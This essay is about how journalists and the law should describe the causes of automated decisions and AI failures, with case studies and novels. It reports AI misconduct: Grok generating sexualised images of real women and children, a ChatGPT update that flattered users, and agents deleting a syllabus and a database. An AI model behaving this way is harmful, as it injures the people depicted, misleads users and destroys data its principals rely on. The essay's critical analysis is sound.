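People have long disagreed about whether those affected by a decision need to know what caused it, or only enough to challenge it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues for justifiable AI instead of explainable AI, using credit scoring as its example. Under this approach, a lender must show that the refusal was right given the facts and the law, and can't substitute an account of the model's calculations. This is attractive when nobody can fully explain those calculations. It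 also fits how people usually contest decisions. Oran cleared his name without knowing why the city had selected him, because the dispute was about a loan, not his score.

The reason given for a decision can also hide its cause. A city might justify investigating someone by pointing to an unexplained payment, when it上 selected her because she was a woman with a child. The payment might be a good reason to ask questions. But if the city would not have investigated a man with the same payment, she has a complaint that she could not discover from the city's justification.

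The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC quotes, says that how much a person needs to know about a decision depends on their other rights. Someone with a right to correct their data needs to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used. BEUC applies this to the AI Act and argues that an explanation should let people recognise possible breaches of the Act and complain to a regulator. It also wants deployers to offer explanations unprompted and to give reasons for any refusal.

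That is a lot to expect of the deployer, which would have to supply the evidence for a complaint against itself. A regulator that can demand the company's records is more likely to find a breach than a customer reading the company's letter. But the regulator needs a reason to look, and a specific claim in the letter, such as which data the company used, gives the customer something to check against the facts of her own life.

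By Kaminski's test, Ceelie needed to know the cause. The investigators found no wrongdoing, so she had no penalty to appeal and no finding to dispute. The investigation itself harmed her, and the only decision she could object to was the one that put her on the list. The Houston teachers were in a similar position, because the case against them rested on the score. Their settlement barred the district from using a score to dismiss teachers unless it gave them a way to check it, but did not require anyone to explain the scores.

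## Telling what happened when nobody knows the whole

Anyone who tells Pepita Ceelie's story has to say why Rotterdam investigated her, but even the reporters who had the city's fraud model could not be sure. Investigators, journalists and novelists often face gaps like this. A narrative can hide the gap from readers because it arranges events so that each seems to lead to the next.

### The causes people pick

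Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 social-science publications on how people explain things to one another. One finding is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Ceelie might want to know why the city chose her instead of her neighbour, or why it opened an investigation instead of phoning. The city could answer the first question by pointing to differences between the two files, and the second by citing its policy.

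*Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrast makes explanation easier, because one only has to understand the difference between the two cases. But the choice of comparison determines what looks like the cause. If we compare the flattering version of ChatGPT with the version before it, the cause seems to be changes to training, but it seems to be a missing test if we compare OpenAI with a company that tests for flattery before a launch.

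People also explain events selectively. According to Miller, they rarely expect the complete cause and settle on one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, with biases affecting which ones they pick. This works badly when no single cause made the difference. In the invented reward calculation for ChatGPT, training favours flattery once the weight of the primary signal falls below 0.625. Suppose three teams each lower the weight by 0.1, taking it from 0.8 to 0.5. Without any one of these changes, it would still have fallen to 0.6, so each team can truthfully say that the model would have learned to flatter anyway, even though the three changes together caused it. The same can happen inside a network. If several groups of neurons each push an answer well past the point where it changes, switching off one group has no visible effect, and someone looking for the responsible part may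 conclude that there isn't one.

Miller's review also found that people are less satisfied by probabilities than by causes. This is a problem for anyone writing about chatbots, because the strongest result engineers can get may be something like "the new rule made this reply six times as likely."

### Why a story can satisfy without explaining

The novelist E. M. Forster wrote that "The king died and then the queen died of grief" is a plot because the grief supplies a cause. Velleman (2003) argues in *Narrative Explanation* that a story doesn't need a causal link. If the queen laughs at the king's death and later slips on a banana peel, the audience still feels that the story has ended properly. In an example from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys and later dies when a statue of Mitys falls on him. The murder didn't make the statue fall, but the man's death satisfies the audience's indignation.

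On Velleman's account, events make a story when they arouse a feeling and resolve it. The audience then knows how it feels about the events and can easily believe it knows why they happened. Velleman says such an audience "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure", and he warns that lawyers' stories may persuade juries in this way.

An account of the Tempe crash can seem complete too early. A woman died, records showed a television programme streaming on the operator's phone, and the operator pleaded guilty. A reader who knows only this already has someone to be angry at, but hasn't learned that the software discarded the pedestrian's path each time it relabelled her. A company's apology can also make a story seem finished. OpenAI withdrew its update and admitted a mistake, but nobody reported testing the suspected causes one by one.

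Velleman argues from examples and asks readers to examine their own reactions, so he doesn't establish how often the error occurs. He also doesn't deny that stories usually contain causes. Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, gives narrative a more useful role. On a common philosophical view, one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second in a predictable way. Siegel denies that providing a model of such relations amounts to understanding them. A researcher might use a diagram of several hundred interacting features to predict what happens when she switches one off, and still be unable to say what the network is doing. She may come to understand it by telling it as a sequence ("first it finds the state, then the capital"). She can check that sequence by replacing Texas with another state inside the model, whereas a reader has no comparable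 way to check whether their indignation is directed at the right person.

### Verbs of motive and causes chosen afterwards

A verb can imply a motive that nobody has established. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, object to a New York Times sentence in which an automatic grader "teaches itself how to score". The software compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had given it. The two authors drew their list from more than 50 stories in five publications, according to their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

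Their first pitfall is describing AI systems as taking actions independent of human supervision. That was sound advice in 2022, but it needs revising now that software agents run commands while their users do something else. "The agent deleted the files" can be plain fact. The trouble starts with verbs that claim more than the record contains:

- "Deleted" needs a log of the commands.
- "Tried to delete" needs a log in which one attempt failed and the agent then sought the same result by other means.
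- "Wanted to delete" implies a tendency that would appear in other circumstances, so someone has to test the agent in other circumstances.
- "Decided" is safe for a person who had the authority to choose. In "the algorithm decided to refuse her", it hides whoever ruled that a certain score means refusal.

"Detected fraud" has a different fault. It assumes that there was fraud to detect, when the system only produced a high score.

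Official reports avoid most of these verbs but still have to rank causes. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash gave one probable cause and several contributing ones, but a headline has room for only the probable cause.

Hindsight makes the ranking look easier than it was. If testers feel uneasy about 20 of every 100 software launches and two of those 20 turn out badly, someone reporting on either failure can truthfully write that managers ignored a warning. A fair report would also mention that 18 of the 20 warnings were false alarms.

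### A chatbot as a witness to its own failure

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or without clothes. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On 28 December, Grok posted a sexualised image of two young girls.

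Several news organisations then reported that Grok had accepted the blame. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a commentary on the coverage, collects the headlines. Reuters began its headline with "Grok says safeguard lapses led to", and Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok "Apologizes". CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem.

Grok wrote the apology because a user had told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) prints it beside a second letter, written when someone asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology". The first letter expresses deep regret, while the second dismisses the image as "just pixels" and tells critics to log off. The users' requests determined which attitude Grok expressed, so neither letter is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.

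Reporters could also check some of the claims in the apologetic letter. The date of the image was public. Another claim was that xAI was reviewing its safeguards, but reporters had no reason to think Grok knew whether this was true. When Reuters asked xAI, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Days later, WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok had posted in under five minutes. Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting.

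xAI did eventually act. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that Musk had to restrict Grok after worldwide outrage. This overtook Techdirt's complaint that nothing was changing, but it doesn't make the letter a reliable source, any more than a coin toss becomes a forecast when it comes up right.

Language models have some unreliable access to their own internal states, and an agent that can read its own logs may summarise them correctly, so Techdirt's rule that a language model can never confess to anything is slightly too broad. A reporter can test a chatbot's account of a failure by also asking about one that never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT to revisit advice it had never given, which was to hire a giraffe as chief executive. If a chatbot explains an invented failure as readily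 as a real one, its explanation of the real one is very weak evidence of what happened.

Stories about agents that destroy data need the same caution. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's sentence about its "own carelessness" in the headline and calls it an admission. The agent's commands, its permissions and the state of the backups would explain much more. The summary of Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, the tool involved. Another company makes Cursor, which can run Anthropic's models. That mistake matters more than anything in the apology to a reader who wants to know who is responsible for the loss.

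In the Grok case, reporters could truthfully have written: "A user asked Grok for an apology, and it produced one that blamed lapses in safeguards. xAI did not answer questions about the images."

### Whether written explanations improve understanding

Companies can now attach fluent explanations to any prediction, and people like them. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), a general audience found written narratives based on SHAP values the more convincing interpretation in 93.2% of cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people charts like those SHAP and LIME produce, with and without explanations written by a language model. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. The gain was largest for those who had seen the fewest such charts.

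*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt that they understood a model after reading its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly reports that as noise increased, participants predicted a system's behaviour less accurately but still rated the system as equally predictable.

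*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether a narrative contains usable information beyond the SHAP values. The task was to predict whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to its inputs. Predictions were right 53.3% of the time with the values alone and 57.9% of the time with the values and a narrative. The difference could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a real benefit.

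Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested misplaced trust most directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics exam problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
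|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments and reasoning texts both made people accept many more right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four percentage points with the one-sided argument and not at all with the reasoning text. These figures are less damning than the paper's conclusion that both are "persuasive but not informative". Arguments on both sides look best, but with 25 people in each group and about 100 wrong answers to judge, the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance.

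Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. But the arguments had played no part in the AI's reasoning, because a different model wrote them afterwards.

### Three ways fiction keeps the gap visible

Novelists can invent a machine's reasons or choose to leave them out, as storytellers have long left out people's reasons. In a tale by Herodotus that Velleman discusses, the captive king Psammenitus shows no reaction when his daughter walks past as a servant and his son is led to execution, then breaks down at the sight of an old servant. Herodotus doesn't say why. The critic Walter Benjamin thought this omission was why the tale could still astonish people after thousands of years. Readers since Montaigne have supplied their own theories.

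**Assembled testimony.** Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011) is written as a file of evidence. After a war against machines, a soldier named Cormac Wallace transcribes an archive of security footage, interviews and intercepted calls that the machines recorded. The form conveys well how an organised attack looks to the people inside it. Each early victim sees one malfunctioning robot or toy, and only a reader with the whole file sees a pattern. Any investigator would also ask what the machines left out.

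But Wilson soon explains the cause. Early in the book, footage shows the artificial mind Archos telling the scientist who created it why the human era must end. Readers take the speech as true because villains in thrillers explain their motives. After the Grok letters, they might want more evidence. Later chapters even tell events from a robot's point of view, which no camera could have recorded.

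**A narrator with limited knowledge.** Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is a solar-powered artificial companion who comes to believe that the Sun can heal people. When Josie, the girl she looks after, is dying, Klara bargains with the Sun and helps damage a machine whose smoke blocks its light. Later, sunlight floods Josie's room and she recovers. Ishiguro never says what cured her. The episode is a good test of Velleman's theory because the recovery resolves the reader's fear so completely that the missing cause hardly seems to matter.

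The novel shows how sensible a false theory can be to someone who has seen only a shop window and a house. It can't show opacity from the outside, because the reader, unlike the people around Klara, has her thoughts in clear English throughout. Near the end, a man named Capaldi tells her that people mistrust machines like her because they can't see how she reaches her decisions, and he asks to open up her workings. That could never give him the kind of access the reader has had, since a real network's activations don't come as first-person prose.

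**Human commentary on a greater mind.** Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science", first published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as a journal editorial. Genetically altered people called metahumans do research far beyond the abilities of ordinary scientists, who now spend their careers interpreting metahuman publications and taking apart metahuman devices. Chiang includes no metahuman speech or thought, so he never claims to understand what his human characters cannot. The story shows very well how a profession might adapt to results it can't follow. But it has almost no events, and it could not explain why a particular device failed or a particular patient died.

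Stanisław Lem took a greater risk in *Golem XIV* (1981), which takes the form of an edition of lectures by a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war, with a foreword and an afterword by human editors. Golem warns its listeners that it has to simplify. But Lem could only give it ideas he could think of himself, and readers can follow its views on human evolution well enough to disagree with them. The afterword is better at preserving the gap between Golem's understanding and that of humans, because Golem has stopped communicating and the humans can only compare theories about why.

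### One refusal, five claims

A reporter can't invent a reason, but has to choose how much to claim. Suppose Danuta Wrona, who moved from Poland, applies to a city council for help with her rent. A neural network scores each application for the risk that it contains false information, and the council automatically refuses any that score 0.70 or more. Hers scores 0.74. The network has no input for nationality, but it has one for whether the applicant asked for an interpreter, and she did.

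Later tests show that her score would have been 0.66 without the request for an interpreter. The council refused 30% of foreign-born applicants and 12% of others. When an auditor marks every application as requesting an interpreter, the system refuses 21% of them, compared with 14% when none are marked that way.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who could hold it | Strongest truthful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
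| Her score passed a threshold | The recorded score, and the threshold and rule in force that day | The council or its supplier | "The system scored her application 0.74, and the council refused every application that scored 0.70 or more." |
| Changing one input reverses the result | Her record as it then stood, run through the same version of the model with one entry changed | The council, or an auditor with both | "Without her request for an interpreter, the system would have scored her 0.66 and the council would have approved her." |
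| The model treats a group differently | All decisions matched with places of birth, and a test that changes only the suspect input | An auditor or court with access to the council's records | "The council refused foreign-born applicants two and a half times as often as others. Asking for an interpreter by itself raised the refusal rate by half." |
| An internal part causes the effect | The weights, and tests that weaken this part and comparable parts | The supplier, or researchers with the weights | "Weakening one group of neurons that responds to interpreter requests takes her score below the threshold. Weakening similar groups does not." |
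| It refused her because she is foreign | The tests above, and documents showing why the council used this input | Council staff, or a court that can order disclosure | "The system refused her because she asked for an interpreter, which foreign-born applicants do far more often than others." |

The second claim gives one reason without implying that it is the only one, since two more years at the same address might also have got her approved. Reporters can still justify choosing to mention the interpreter, because the law may protect her from being penalised for her language.

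The two figures in the third row measure different things, as in the Rotterdam tests. Foreign-born applicants might also have shorter rental histories or more irregular pay, so the gap between 30% and 12% isn't all due to interpreters.

The claim about neurons is the hardest to support. It also adds the least to Wrona's complaint, because the test on her own record has already connected the request to the refusal. The claim becomes useful when the council wants to repair the system, because if the same neurons also respond to a foreign bank account, removing the question about interpreters won't solve the problem.

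The last claim, that she was refused "because she is foreign", goes beyond the others, though it sounds like a summary of them. A deaf applicant born in the city who asked for a sign-language interpreter could be refused for the same reason, and a Polish applicant who needed no interpreter might be approved. The claim therefore misdescribes how the network decided, even if a court finds that the council discriminated indirectly. The Dutch human-rights institute has found indirect discrimination in selection by language.

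A statement about motive could be accurate if it described people. Suppose an email shows that staff added the question about interpreters to find foreign applicants. The reporter could then write: "The council designed its system to single out foreign applicants, and refused her because of a question it had added for that purpose." The motive is the staff's, and anyone can read the email that is evidence for it.

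### Responsibility without a known mechanism

Some critics will object that this care helps companies, because a company that keeps its records secret will get very mild coverage if reporters may write only what someone has tested. The worry is not new. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* notes that Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer and treating bugs as inevitable among the barriers to accountability, along with the problem of many hands. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* accepts that uninterpretable models threaten decision-makers' ability to account for their systems, but adds that people may overestimate the problem.

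The last pitfall Kapoor and Narayanan list, "the fallacy of inscrutability", answers part of the objection. They criticise journalists for calling systems black boxes instead of holding developers accountable for how those systems perform. They point out that rules against discrimination concern how a system treats people, which anyone with access can examine from outside. They go too far in calling the term "black box" a category error, because many questions about the internal workings of large networks really are hard to answer, though a company's responsibility seldom depends on those questions.

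Wrona's council may truthfully say it doesn't know why its network gives so much weight to interpreters. But it chose the inputs and the threshold, let the system refuse people automatically, and either tested it on foreign-born applicants or didn't. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the promise of efficient, low-cost or "neutral" solutions has led public bodies to adopt such systems. Officials who accept such a promise can be asked what evidence they saw for it.

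The same approach works for Grok. According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, xAI built it to be less restricted than its competitors and in the summer of 2025 added a "Spicy Mode" that allowed sexually suggestive content. In August, a reporter at The Verge found that this mode produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. In September, Business Insider reported that twelve current and former xAI workers had regularly come across child sexual abuse material while working on Grok. If those reports are right, xAI had months of warning before December, and we can establish this without explaining any of the model's activations. xAI later imposed restrictions, which suggests that it could have done so earlier, but this doesn't show how many of the images earlier restrictions would have prevented.

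Sometimes the mechanism does matter. A claimant may have to prove that a particular fault caused her loss, and if the supplier blames the council's data while the council blames the supplier's model, a court may need tests of both. A company can then gain by withholding what those tests require. A reporter can best respond by naming whoever holds the evidence. "Nobody knows why the system refused her" makes the refusal sound like an event no one controls. "The council has her score and will not release it" is just as careful and tells readers whom to ask.
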